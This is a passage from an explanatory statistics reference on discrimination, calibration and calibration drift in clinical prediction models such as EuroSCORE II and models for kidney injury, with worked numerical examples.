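# Calibration drift and stable discrimination in clinical prediction models over several years

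## What do discrimination and calibration mean in a clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's characteristics, such as age, blood results and past illnesses, to estimate the probability of a health event. The event may already be present, such as cancer in an ovarian tumour, or lie in the future, such as death after an operation. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, and calibration is how accurate its probabilities are. Hospitals often use one model for many years, and over that time its probabilities can become too high or too low, which statisticians call calibration drift, while it still ranks patients about as well as it did at the start.

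Heart surgeons have used such models for decades. EuroSCORE, the European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation, appeared in 1999 and was based on patients who had surgery by the end of 1995. Nashef, Roques and colleagues published its successor in *EuroSCORE II* (2012). A surgeon enters the patient's age, sex and kidney function, the urgency of the operation and fourteen other items, and the model estimates the probability that the patient will die in hospital after the operation. EuroSCORE II is still among the most widely used scores in heart surgery, according to the 2026 review *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, although EuroSCORE 3 now exists.

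Kidney injury in hospital, a sudden loss of kidney function during a patient's stay, is a newer prediction target. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes models that Davis and colleagues built to predict it, using data from patients admitted to United States Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003. Some were traditional logistic regressions, which add up weighted risk factors. Others were machine-learning models such as random forests and neural networks.

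Clinicians sometimes need a model only to rank patients. A kidney specialist with time to see ten inpatients today wants the ten at greatest risk, whether the model puts the tenth at 9% or at 30%. At other times clinicians need the predicted probability itself, either to compare it with a risk threshold (the probability at or above which they act) or to tell the patient. Surgeons, for example, use mortality scores to inform consent (Iacobescu, Lunguleac and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*), and a patient considering an operation is told a risk of death, such as 4% or 8%.

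### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the c-statistic (c for concordance), the probability that a random patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. The c-statistic is 1 when every patient with the event ranks above every patient without it, and 0.5 when the ranking is no better than chance.

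This example uses six invented patients so that it can be worked through by hand. Suppose a model predicted their risks of kidney injury as below, and patients A and C developed it. The last column halves each prediction.

| Patient | Kidney injury? | Predicted risk | Prediction halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 70% | 35% |
| B | no | 50% | 25% |
| C | yes | 40% | 20% |
| D | no | 20% | 10% |
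| E | no | 12% | 6% |
| F | no | 8% | 4% |
| All six | 2 of 6 (33%) | average 33% | average 17% |

Pair each patient who had the injury with each patient who did not. Two times four makes eight pairs. A's 70% is higher than the predictions for B, D, E and F, so all four of A's pairs are in the right order. C's 40% is higher than the predictions for D, E and F but lower than B's 50%, so three of C's pairs are right and one is wrong. Seven pairs out of eight gives a c-statistic of 0.875. (A tie would count as half.)

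Many papers report the same quantity as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC). The curve plots the share of patients with the event whom the model flags against the share of patients without the event whom it flags, at every possible threshold. For a binary outcome, the area equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

What counts as a high c-statistic depends on the field. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note that 0.8 might be high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 where prediction is hard. Iacobescu and colleagues report that recent studies found a c-statistic of about 0.8 for EuroSCORE II.

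### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and the observed frequency of events. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the event. Calibration can only be checked in groups, because a single patient either has the event or does not.

Nashef and colleagues checked the calibration of EuroSCORE II by sorting 15,952 patients into ten groups by predicted risk. In the highest-risk group, the model predicted 283 deaths among 1,595 patients, and 280 died. Calibration was worse in the third-lowest group, with about 17 deaths predicted and 5 observed. Across all ten groups, the predicted and observed totals are both 605 deaths, but matching totals are evidence of good calibration only in new patients. The team had built the model from these same patients, and logistic regression sets its constant so that the two totals agree.

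The last column of the table halves every prediction. This leaves all eight comparisons unchanged. A at 35% is still above B at 25%, C at 20% is still below B and above the other three, and the c-statistic is still 0.875. But the probabilities are now too low on average. The original predictions add up to two expected events, and two happened, while the halved ones add up to only one. A ward that acts at 30% would have acted on A, B and C using the original predictions, but would act only on A using the halved ones, so it would miss C, who did have the injury.

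Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its c-statistic in their data was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the c-statistic at 0.91, but the predictions would then count against the more extensive operation even for a woman at extremely high risk of cancer.

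A model can also be well calibrated on average but unable to tell patients apart. If it gives all six patients in the table a risk of 33%, the average predicted risk is exactly right, but every pair is tied, so the c-statistic drops to 0.5.

Real models can rank patients almost equally well but differ in calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two models for ten-year cardiovascular disease risk in two million British patients. The c-statistic was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, so NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, but it overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2, which was well calibrated.

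A model whose predictions are correct on average can still be wrong for some groups of patients. Riley and colleagues tested a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.01, close to the ideal of 1, but predicted risks above 20% were too high. The calibration intercept measures error in the overall level of the predictions, and the calibration slope measures error in their spread. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) suggest at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve, so the six patients above only illustrate the arithmetic.

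Researchers report the c-statistic far more often than calibration. The 2026 systematic review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* discusses an appraisal by Vagliano and colleagues, who found that studies of machine-learning models for kidney injury seldom reported calibration. When a model's users act at a risk threshold, calibration bears more directly on their decision than the c-statistic does.

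### Log-odds

Most work on calibration uses log-odds rather than the percentages above. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A probability of 20% has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39, while 80% has odds of 4 and log-odds of +1.39. A risk of 2% has log-odds of −3.89. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of eˣ/(1+eˣ). A higher probability always means higher log-odds, so the ranking of patients and the c-statistic are the same on both scales.

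The log-odds scale is useful because logistic models add up the effects of risk factors on it. EuroSCORE II starts from a constant of −5.325 and adds a coefficient for each risk factor. For a 70-year-old man having a planned coronary bypass, with no other risk factor in the model, age adds 0.314. This brings the total to −5.011, a predicted risk of death of 0.66%. If he has had heart surgery before, the model adds 1.119, which raises the total to −3.892 and the risk to 2.0%.

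Adding the same 1.119 to the log-odds would take a patient from 20% to 43%. The same step in log-odds therefore changes the probability by more or fewer percentage points, depending on where the patient starts. An error in the constant shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities are all too high or all too low.

### Event rate, case mix and frozen models

The event rate is the share of patients who have the predicted event in a given period. Case mix is the distribution of patient characteristics, such as age, diabetes and emergency admission, in the population where the model is used. The event rate can fall even as patients become older and sicker. In heart surgery, between the original EuroSCORE data of 1995 and the new data of 2010, mean age rose from 62.5 to 64.7 and more patients had severe breathlessness, kidney disease or lung disease, but mortality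 fell from 4.6% to 3.9%.

Case mix also affects the c-statistic. Removing E and F, the two patients at lowest risk, from the table leaves four pairs, three of them in the right order, and lowers the c-statistic from 0.875 to 0.75. The model gives the remaining four patients the same risks as before, but they are more alike and so harder to rank. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues reports the same effect in an external test of 104 cardiovascular models. The median c-statistic was 0.76 in the data used to develop the models and 0.64 in the new data, which came from clinical trials, where patients are often more alike. Adjusting for the difference in patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the population. A c-statistic therefore describes a model in a particular group of patients, and a small fall over the years need not mean that the predictors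 have lost their value.

A frozen model keeps the coefficients and constant it had when development ended. Temporal validation means testing a frozen model on later patients from the same or a similar setting by comparing its predictions with their outcomes. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, advise against setting aside data from one period for this purpose when building a model, because this wastes data that could have been used to develop it. For a model already in use, they recommend continual or periodic checks because they expect populations and care to change.

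Testing a model on a random split of the data cannot show whether its calibration will last. Nashef and colleagues set aside 5,553 patients to test EuroSCORE II, and predicted mortality (3.95%) was close to observed mortality (4.18%). But those patients had their operations in the same twelve weeks of 2010 as everyone else in the study, so the result doesn't show whether the model was still well calibrated in 2015 or 2020.

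The same team also ran the old model on the 2010 patients. The logistic version of the original EuroSCORE predicted that 7.57% would die, nearly twice the 3.9% who did, but its c-statistic was still 0.79. As with the halved table, the ranking was good but the probabilities were wrong, this time far too high. The original data came from eight European countries and the 2010 data from 43 countries worldwide, so the gap combines the effects of time and place. Models can also underestimate risk. In *Early Mortality in Reoperative Cardiac Surgery* (2026), EuroSCORE II had a c-statistic of 0.80 among patients having repeat heart surgery, but 1.46 times as many died as it predicted. These patients were at unusually high risk, which may explain the underestimate better than the model's age does.

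To separate the effect of time from the effects of place and patient selection, researchers need to apply the same unchanged model at the same hospitals for many years. They can then see whether discrimination, measured by the c-statistic, stays stable, and whether calibration changes, meaning how far and in which direction the predicted probabilities drift from observed outcomes.

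## How are calibration-in-the-large and the calibration slope measured over time?

Researchers usually measure how far a frozen model's predicted probabilities are from the actual risks by fitting two small logistic regressions separately to each year's patients. Both regressions relate each patient's outcome to the risk the frozen model predicted, and neither changes that model. In the formulas below, p̂ is a patient's predicted probability, P(Y=1) is the actual probability of the event, and logit means log-odds.

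### Calibration-in-the-large and the O:E ratio

The simpler regression has a slope fixed at 1:

logit P(Y=1) = a + logit(p̂)

Calibration-in-the-large is the intercept, a, of a logistic regression that assumes every patient's predicted log-odds need the same correction. The regression includes logit(p̂) as an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1, so a is the only quantity estimated. The estimate is the value of a that makes the corrected probabilities add up to the observed number of events. It is 0 when predictions are right on average, negative when they are too high and positive when they are too low.

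The size of a is easier to grasp as eᵃ, the factor by which the actual odds differ from the predicted odds. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on 894 women, a was 0.81, so the women's odds of cancer were about 2.2 times what the model predicted.

The O:E ratio measures the same kind of error without log-odds. It is the number of observed events divided by the expected number, which is the sum of the model's predicted probabilities. In the ADNEX test, 434 women had a malignant tumour and the expected number was about 353, so the ratio was 1.23. A value below 1 means overprediction. Some papers report the inverse, E:O, so it helps to check which one a table uses.

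The rest of this reference uses an invented example. A hospital admits 10,000 patients a year and predicts their risk of kidney injury with a frozen model. To keep the arithmetic simple, every prediction is 2%, 10% or 50%.

| Predicted risk | Year 0: patients | Expected events | Observed events | Year 5: patients | Expected events | Observed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,500 | 90 | 90 | 5,000 | 100 | 48 |
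| 10% | 4,600 | 460 | 460 | 4,250 | 425 | 212 |
| 50% | 900 | 450 | 450 | 750 | 375 | 240 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 900 | 500 |

Between year 0 and year 5, the observed event rate falls from 10% to 5%, while the mean predicted risk falls only from 10% to 9%. The O:E ratio therefore falls from 1 to about 0.56, and the calibration intercept a falls from 0 to about −0.75. Each patient's actual odds in year 5 are a little under half of the predicted odds.

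Subtracting the log-odds of 9% from the log-odds of 5% gives only −0.63, so a cannot be calculated from the two averages. A shift of −0.75 roughly halves a risk of 2% or 10%, but it lowers a risk of 50% only to 32%. Because of the 750 high-risk patients, the total falls by less than half, so comparing the averages makes the shift look smaller than it was for each patient.

For the same reason, one value of a can correspond to different O:E ratios. Van Calster and colleagues simulated patients with an event rate of 30% and added 0.75 to every log-odds predicted by a correct model. The fixed-slope regression correctly estimated a as −0.75, and the O:E ratio was 0.68. In the kidney example, the same a corresponds to a ratio of 0.56 because most of the risks are low. When the event rate changes over the years, a is the more stable measure, but the O:E ratio is easier to explain to a clinician.

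### The calibration slope

The other regression leaves both the intercept and the slope free:

logit P(Y=1) = α + b·logit(p̂)

Here b is the calibration slope and α is the recalibration intercept. If the predicted log-odds of two patients differ by 1, their actual log-odds differ by b on average. A slope of 1 means that the predictions are spread out by the right amount. If the slope is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, so high predicted risks tend to be too high and low ones too low, relative to the average. If it is above 1, the predictions are too close together.

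Suppose α is −0.8 and b is 0.6. A predicted risk of 2% has log-odds of −3.89. Multiplying by 0.6 and subtracting 0.8 gives −3.14, an actual risk of about 4%. By the same calculation, the actual risk is about 12% when the prediction is 12%, and about 31% when the prediction is 50%. Predictions above 12% are therefore too high, and those below it are too low. The 50% prediction is 25 times the 2% prediction, but the actual risk is about seven times as high.

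Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for coronary artery disease that was built on 5,677 patients with chest pain, 31% of whom had the disease, and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the predictions were too high on average and too extreme. They were too high even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck, at 44%, so the event rate alone is not a reliable guide to the direction of miscalibration.

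Slopes above 1 also occur, particularly with some machine-learning methods. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports models that predict whether bacteria from intensive care patients will resist the antibiotic vancomycin, built on admissions from earlier years and tested on 259 later ones. The slopes of three tree-based models were 1.41, 2.41 and 1.46. After a correction fitted only to the earlier admissions, they were 0.94, 1.02 and 1.01. Because that correction also worked on the later admissions, the models' predictions were probably not extreme enough from the start, and the high slopes are poor evidence of drift.

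The direction of the calibration slope is easy to get backwards. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The direction is correct in the main text of the 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, but slopes above 1 are mislabelled as too extreme in a supplementary table.

The name "calibration slope" can also mislead readers into treating the slope as a full measure of calibration. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, traced the statistic to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who called it a measure of spread and never used the word calibration. They found that 17 of 33 validation papers from 2016 and 2017 reported the slope as their only measure of calibration. When they added 30 mm Hg to every prediction from an equation for the difference between a patient's blood pressure at the clinic and at home, the predictions became useless,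 but the slope stayed at 1.015. The slope also misses the kidney model's error in year 5, when b is 1 and the model predicts 900 events instead of 500.

Stevens and Poppe also compared the slope with other measures in 12 validations of a model for deep vein thrombosis. The slope's correlation was 0.95 with the c-statistic and close to zero with the E:O ratio. This is only one model, but it suggests that if the c-statistic holds steady over the years in a long-running study, the slope may too, and any drift will then be visible mainly in a and the O:E ratio.

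### Why a and α are different numbers

Papers often use "the calibration intercept" for either a or α. The two are equal when b is 1, as in the kidney example. Otherwise they can differ a great deal, even in sign.

A predicted risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, so the term b·logit(p̂) vanishes and α is the actual log-odds of patients with that prediction. In many hospital models very few patients have a predicted risk that high, so α describes patients at the edge of the data.

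If the model above, with α of −0.8 and b of 0.6, is applied to 10,000 patients, of whom 8,000 have a predicted risk of 2%, 1,500 of 12% and 500 of 50%, it predicts 160 + 180 + 250 = 590 events. The patients' actual risks give about 333 + 180 + 155 = 668 events. The O:E ratio is therefore 1.13, and the calibration-in-the-large, a, is about +0.17. On average the model predicts too few events, although α is strongly negative. Someone who mistook α for the calibration-in-the-large would conclude that the predictions were much too high, and lowering them would make the average error worse.

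Similarly, when Van Calster and colleagues doubled every log-odds of a correct model in their simulations, α was 0 by construction and b was 0.5, but a was 0.63.

Packages for the statistics program R differ in which intercept they report, which makes the mix-up more likely. According to the documentation of pmcalibration, the widely used function val.prob in the package rms reports α, the intercept from the regression with the free slope. The function in pmcalibration estimates a, as does CalibrationCurves, whose manual gives the two intercepts different symbols. If a research team switched packages halfway through a ten-year series, the plotted intercept could jump even if neither the model nor the patients had changed.

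### The yearly procedure

1. **Freeze the model.** Save the coefficients and constant, along with the units of each predictor and the rule for filling in missing values. For a machine-learning model, save the exact software version. Riley and colleagues advise calculating the predictions with code and not by hand.
2. **Select each year's patients by the same rules.** The patients should be those for whom clinicians would use the model, with predictors recorded at the moment of prediction and the outcome defined as before. Record any change in a definition along with its date.
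3. **Score every patient.** Calculate p̂ and its log-odds, and keep the distribution of predictions as well as the mean. Some algorithms can output a probability of exactly 0 or 1, for which log-odds do not exist, so the analyst needs a fixed rule for these and should use it every year.
4. **Estimate the measures for each year.** Fit the fixed-slope regression for a and the free-slope regression for b, and calculate the O:E ratio and the c-statistic. Give each a 95% interval.
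5. **Plot them against calendar year.** Draw a line at the ideal value of 0 for a and of 1 for b and the O:E ratio. The event rate and the mean predicted risk belong on the same page, since the O:E ratio is one divided by the other.
6. **Draw a smoothed calibration curve for each period.** A period can be one year, or several years if events are rare.

Analysts often use the bootstrap to get the intervals in step 4. They draw a sample of the same size from that year's patients, with replacement, recalculate every measure, and repeat this several hundred times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure is its interval. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, a study of lung cancer patients, uses 500 such samples and reports the intercept a from the offset regression, the slope and smoothed curves together.

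For the kidney model, the procedure gives these results. The intervals come from standard approximations.

| Measure | Ideal | Year 0 | Year 5 | 95% interval, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | – | 10% | 5% | |
| Mean predicted risk | – | 10% | 9% | |
| O:E ratio | 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Calibration-in-the-large (a) | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.85 to −0.65 |
| Calibration slope (b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 to 1.07 |
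| c-statistic | – | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.83 |

A hospital with a tenth as many patients would have much wider intervals, roughly −1.06 to −0.44 for a and 0.77 to 1.23 for b. It could still be confident that its predictions were too high, but it could not detect a moderate change in the slope from a single year of data. The smallest detectable drift therefore depends on the number of events in each time window.

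A single year's result can also look like drift when there is none. The CalibrationCurves manual includes two artificial datasets generated by the same process. A model built on one and tested on the other has an a of 0.22 (interval 0.003 to 0.44) and a slope of 0.82 (0.67 to 0.98). Both intervals exclude the ideal value. Chance and overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its development data, can produce such figures without any drift.

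A slope of 0.82 in year 5 is evidence of drift only if the slope was closer to 1 in year 0. The year 0 baseline should come from patients who were not in the development data, because in that data a logistic regression automatically has a calibration-in-the-large (a) of 0 and, unless the developers shrank its coefficients, a slope of 1. Comparing later years with those values can make a model that was slightly miscalibrated from the start appear to have drifted.

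### Calibration curves

Van Calster and colleagues (2019) distinguish four levels of calibration. Mean calibration means that the average predicted risk matches the overall event rate, which a and the O:E ratio measure. Weak calibration also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too moderate, which b measures. Moderate calibration means that predictions match observed event rates at every level of predicted risk. Strong calibration requires a match for every combination of predictor values, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unattainable in practice.

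Analysts check moderate calibration with a calibration curve, which plots the observed proportion of events on the vertical axis against the predicted risk on the horizontal axis. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and predictions are too high where the curve is below it. The curve is drawn with a smoother such as loess, which estimates the event rate at each predicted risk mainly from patients with similar predictions. The free-slope regression also gives a curve, but α and b alone determine its shape, so it cannot reveal some errors, such as predictions that are too high at both low and high risks but too low in between.

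Such errors can leave the summary numbers untouched. Suppose that the 10,000 kidney patients of year 5 had these outcomes instead:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 156 | 3.1% |
| 10% | 4,250 | 425 | 325 | 7.6% |
| 50% | 750 | 375 | 419 | 56% |
| All | 10,000 | 900 | 900 | 9% |

The O:E ratio is 1, the calibration intercept a is 0 and the calibration slope b is almost exactly 1. Yet the low-risk patients have 50% more events than the model predicted, and the middle group has about 25% fewer. A smoothed calibration curve would cross the diagonal twice.

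Many papers plot only grouped points, usually ten groups of equal size. This can hide errors at high predicted risks, as Riley and colleagues explain using the heart attack model they tested, for which a was 0.019 (−0.026 to 0.064) but the slope was 0.72. Nine of the ten groups had predictions below 20% and the top group averaged about 40%, so the plotted points stopped at 40%, below the predictions with the worst errors. The smoothed curve covered the whole range and showed that for predictions above 30%, the actual risk was 5 to 30 percentage points lower than predicted.

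Riley and colleagues also ask for a confidence band around the curve, a square plot with undistorted axes, and a histogram of the predictions underneath. In a study over several years, the histogram also shows whether a bend at the high end of the curve in year 5 involves hundreds of patients or only a few.

A calibration curve can follow the diagonal even when the model is wrong for subgroups. If a model predicts too high a risk for men and too low a risk for women, the two errors can cancel at every predicted risk. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) took a correct model and moved most of its probabilities up or down by 4 percentage points at random. The O:E ratio was still 1.000 and a was −0.001, but the slope fell to 0.89 and the c-statistic fell slightly, from 0.746 to 0.737. Separate curves for groups chosen in advance, for example by age, sex or hospital, can reveal errors in those groups,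 though each curve has fewer events and so a wider confidence band.

### Calibration indices and the Brier score

Several indices summarize a calibration curve as one number that researchers can plot by year. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between each patient's predicted risk and the smoothed curve at that risk. The estimated calibration index (ECI) averages the squared distances instead, often relative to a model that gives everyone the same risk. The expected calibration error (ECE), common in machine learning, divides patients into groups and averages the absolute difference between each group's mean predicted risk and observed event rate, weighted by group size.

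Unlike a and b, these indices respond to curved errors. In the table above, a and b are ideal, but the average distance is 0.02, or 2 percentage points. However, the indices don't show whether predictions are too high or too low. The kidney model's ICI is 0.04 in the original year 5, and it would also be 0.04 if the model had predicted 4 points too low for everyone.

These measures also give more weight to errors that affect more patients. The heart attack model's predictions above 30% were much too high, but its ICI was only 0.017 because most patients had low predicted risks, where calibration was good. Whether these errors matter depends on the decision the model is used for. Riley and colleagues point out that doctors would probably treat a patient at high risk and one at very high risk alike, and that the model was well calibrated between 5% and 10%, where clinical thresholds are more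 likely to lie.

Small samples push the indices up. In simulations by Van Calster and colleagues with 1,000 patients per dataset, a model with exactly correct probabilities had an average ICI of 0.021 and ECE of 0.033. An ICI that rises from 0.02 to 0.03 in a year with fewer admissions may therefore reflect the smaller sample.

The choice of smoother also affects these indices, most of all the largest error anywhere on the curve. In an example from pmcalibration's documentation, that error is 0.21 with one smoother and 0.35 with another for the same 1,000 simulated patients. A team tracking any of these indices over time needs to use the same smoother, or the same grouping, each year.

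The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The score combines discrimination and calibration, and depends heavily on the event rate. A model that predicts the event rate for every patient scores 0.25 when the rate is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% and 0.0475 when it is 5%.

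The Brier score can improve while calibration worsens. The kidney model's score improved from 0.073 in year 0 to 0.045 in year 5, but over the same period its predictions became almost twice as high as they should be. The score improved because events became rarer, and Brier scores tend to be lower for rare events.

The scaled Brier score corrects for this by comparing the model with one that predicts the event rate for every patient. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one no better than that comparison. In the kidney example it falls from 0.19 to 0.06, but it would have fallen to 0.13 even if the year 5 probabilities had been exactly correct. About half of the fall is therefore due to miscalibration and the rest to the change in patients and event rate, and the score alone cannot separate the two.

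### The guidance on 32 performance measures

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025; preprint December 2024), Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. Three measure discrimination, six calibration, nine overall performance, eleven classification at a threshold and three clinical utility.

Each measure was judged on two requirements. It should be proper, so that on average no wrong model can score better than the correct probabilities. It should also have a clear focus, either on statistical performance alone or on the quality of decisions with the consequences of errors properly included. Seventeen measures meet both requirements and fourteen meet one. The F1 score, a popular measure in machine learning, meets neither. It combines the share of flagged patients who have the event with the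 share of patients with the event who are flagged.

The guidance rates four things as essential to report: the c-statistic, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks separately for patients with and without the event. All six calibration measures (a, b, the O:E ratio, ICI, ECI and ECE) meet both requirements, but it rates them as optional because each gives only a partial picture.

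Riley and colleagues go somewhat further and want a, b and the O:E ratio reported together alongside the curve. This is more useful for a study of drift, because the 2024 guidance mainly addresses a single validation, where a reader can study one plot closely. Over fifteen years, a trend is much easier to see in yearly values of a with intervals than in fifteen separate curves. The curves are still needed to check that a and b describe the error properly.

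The guidance is firmer about classification measures, such as accuracy, and its ADNEX example gives a good reason to leave them out of a yearly series. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX to correct its underestimated risks. The O:E ratio went from 1.23 to 1.00, the slope from 0.93 to 1.00 and the ICI from 0.094 to 0.014, while the c-statistic stayed at 0.911. But at the 10% threshold that doctors often use for this model, accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.76, because the corrected risks put more women with benign tumours above 10%. Accuracy counts each of these false positives as heavily as a missed cancer, although a 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad. A hospital that tracked accuracy would have concluded that recalibration had made the model worse.

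## Why can the ranking survive when the probabilities go wrong?

The c-statistic depends only on the order of the predicted risks, while calibration depends on their values. In the kidney example, the c-statistic barely changed between year 0 and year 5, although by then the model predicted almost twice as many events as occurred.

### Distortions that keep the order

Applying a strictly increasing function, meaning one that always gives a higher output for a higher input, to every predicted risk does not change the c-statistic. Examples include halving the risks, squaring them or adding a constant to their log-odds. If a patient with the event had a higher predicted risk than a patient without it, that patient's risk is still higher afterwards, and tied patients stay tied, so every pair counts as before.

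A function that is flat in places breaks the proof because it creates new ties. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) points this out in an appendix on ranking measures. If hospital software displayed every risk above 50% as 50%, patients A and B in the six-patient table would tie, and the c-statistic would fall from 0.875 to 0.81.

Applying a strictly increasing function g to every predicted risk preserves the ranking of patients but generally not calibration. Suppose a model is calibrated, so one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% has the event. If g changes their predicted risk to 10%, one in five still has the event, so the new prediction is wrong. The same reasoning applies to every other risk the model predicts, so the model stays calibrated only if g leaves all its predictions unchanged.

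Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, describe the c-statistic as a measure of how an ideally calibrated version of the model would perform. If the c-statistic is high in year 5, the predictors may therefore still separate patients well, but someone would have to correct the probabilities before a clinician could rely on them.

This argument applies when the same patients are scored in two ways. A hospital tracking a frozen model instead uses the same formulas on a new group of patients every year. The c-statistic can then change, and whether it does depends on what has changed in the population.

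### When only the event rate changes

In the simplest case, events become rarer, but patients who have the event look the same as before, and so do patients who don't. Machine-learning researchers call this label shift, and Bayes' rule gives its exact effect on the probabilities.

Let π be the event rate. Let f₁(x) be how common a set of predictor values x is among patients with the event, and f₀(x) how common it is among patients without it. Bayes' rule in odds form is:

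odds of the event given x = π/(1−π) × f₁(x)/f₀(x)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

logit P(Y=1 | x) = logit(π) + ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]

The event rate appears only in the term logit(π). If the rate changes to π′ while f₁ and f₀ stay fixed, the last term cancels when one year is subtracted from the other:

logit P′(Y=1 | x) − logit P(Y=1 | x) = logit(π′) − logit(π)

The right-hand side does not contain x, so every patient's true log-odds move by the same amount. For a model that was correct before the change, b stays at 1 and a equals the change in the log-odds of the event rate.

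The c-statistic does not change because the distribution of predictions is the same as before among patients with the event and among those without it, and the calculation does not use the relative size of the two groups.

In the kidney example, the event rate falls from 10% to 5%. The log-odds fall by 0.747, from −2.197 to −2.944, which multiplies the odds by 0.474. A predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, but the true odds are now 0.118, so the true risk is about 10.6%. The table applies the same change to a whole year's admissions.

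| Predicted risk | Year 0: event | Year 0: no event | Later: event | Later: no event | Later: actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90 (9%) | 4,410 (49%) | 45 (9%) | 4,655 (49%) | 0.96% |
| 10% | 460 (46%) | 4,140 (46%) | 230 (46%) | 4,370 (46%) | 5.0% |
| 50% | 450 (45%) | 450 (5%) | 225 (45%) | 475 (5%) | 32% |
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |

The percentages in brackets are shares of each column, and they are the same in both periods. The c-statistic is 0.792 both times. The mean predicted risk drops from 10% to 9% because patients with the event tend to have high predictions and there are now fewer of them. This drop reflects only a small part of the fall in the event rate.

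Researchers in effect change only the event rate when they rebalance their training data. When an event is rare, they often duplicate patients with the event, or discard patients without it, until the event rate in the training data is 50%. The predictors within each group stay roughly as they were. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) rebalanced ten clinical datasets in *Tipping the Balance* and tested the models on patients with the original event rate.

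In Andersen and colleagues' data on coronary artery disease, 11.1% of patients had the disease. They trained a logistic model after duplicating events until these made up 50% of the data. Going from 50% back to 11.1% changes the log-odds by −2.08, and the model's calibration intercept was also −2.08, with a slope of 0.98. Its c-statistic was 0.76, the same as for the model trained on the original data. For self-reported diabetes, with 13.9% events, the expected intercept was −1.82. The measured intercept was −1.71 after duplicating events and −1.83 after discarding non-events, while the c-statistic went from 0.83 to 0.82.

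Rebalancing preserved the ranking less reliably when it also altered the predictors. SMOTE, a common method, creates artificial patients with the event by interpolating between real ones. For undiagnosed diabetes, one automated model trained this way had a calibration slope of 0.17, and its c-statistic fell from 0.84 to 0.73. The Bayes argument does not apply here because f₁ in the training data differs from f₁ in real patients.

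It is often doubtful that f₁ and f₀ stay fixed in a hospital over several years. Flores and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable in many clinical settings where the predictors are signs of a condition the patient already has. It is less natural when the model predicts a future event, such as kidney injury next week. Injuries may become less common because doctors have learned to prevent them in one kind of patient, and then the remaining cases look different.

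### Four other kinds of change

**Case mix changes, but risk given the predictors does not.** The hospital admits different patients, but patients with the same predictor values have the same risk as before. If the model was correct for every combination of predictor values, it still is, so the calibration intercept a stays at 0 and the slope b stays at 1. The c-statistic can still change substantially.

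Suppose that in some later year, 2,000 of the kidney model's 10,000 patients have a risk of 2%, 7,600 have a risk of 10% and 400 have a risk of 50%. The model predicts all these risks correctly, and 40 + 760 + 200 = 1,000 patients have events, the same total as in year 0. But the c-statistic falls from 0.79 to 0.66 because most patients now have the same risk.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) gives a real example of this pattern, with a smaller fall, in a model tested at successive dates in the same cohort. Among men, the c-statistic fell from 0.845 to 0.814 as the prediction date moved further from the start of follow-up. Calibration worsened only slightly, with the ICI rising from 0.001 after one year to 0.003 after four. The paper's likely explanation is that men at high risk had their events early and left the cohort, so the remaining men were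 healthier and more alike.

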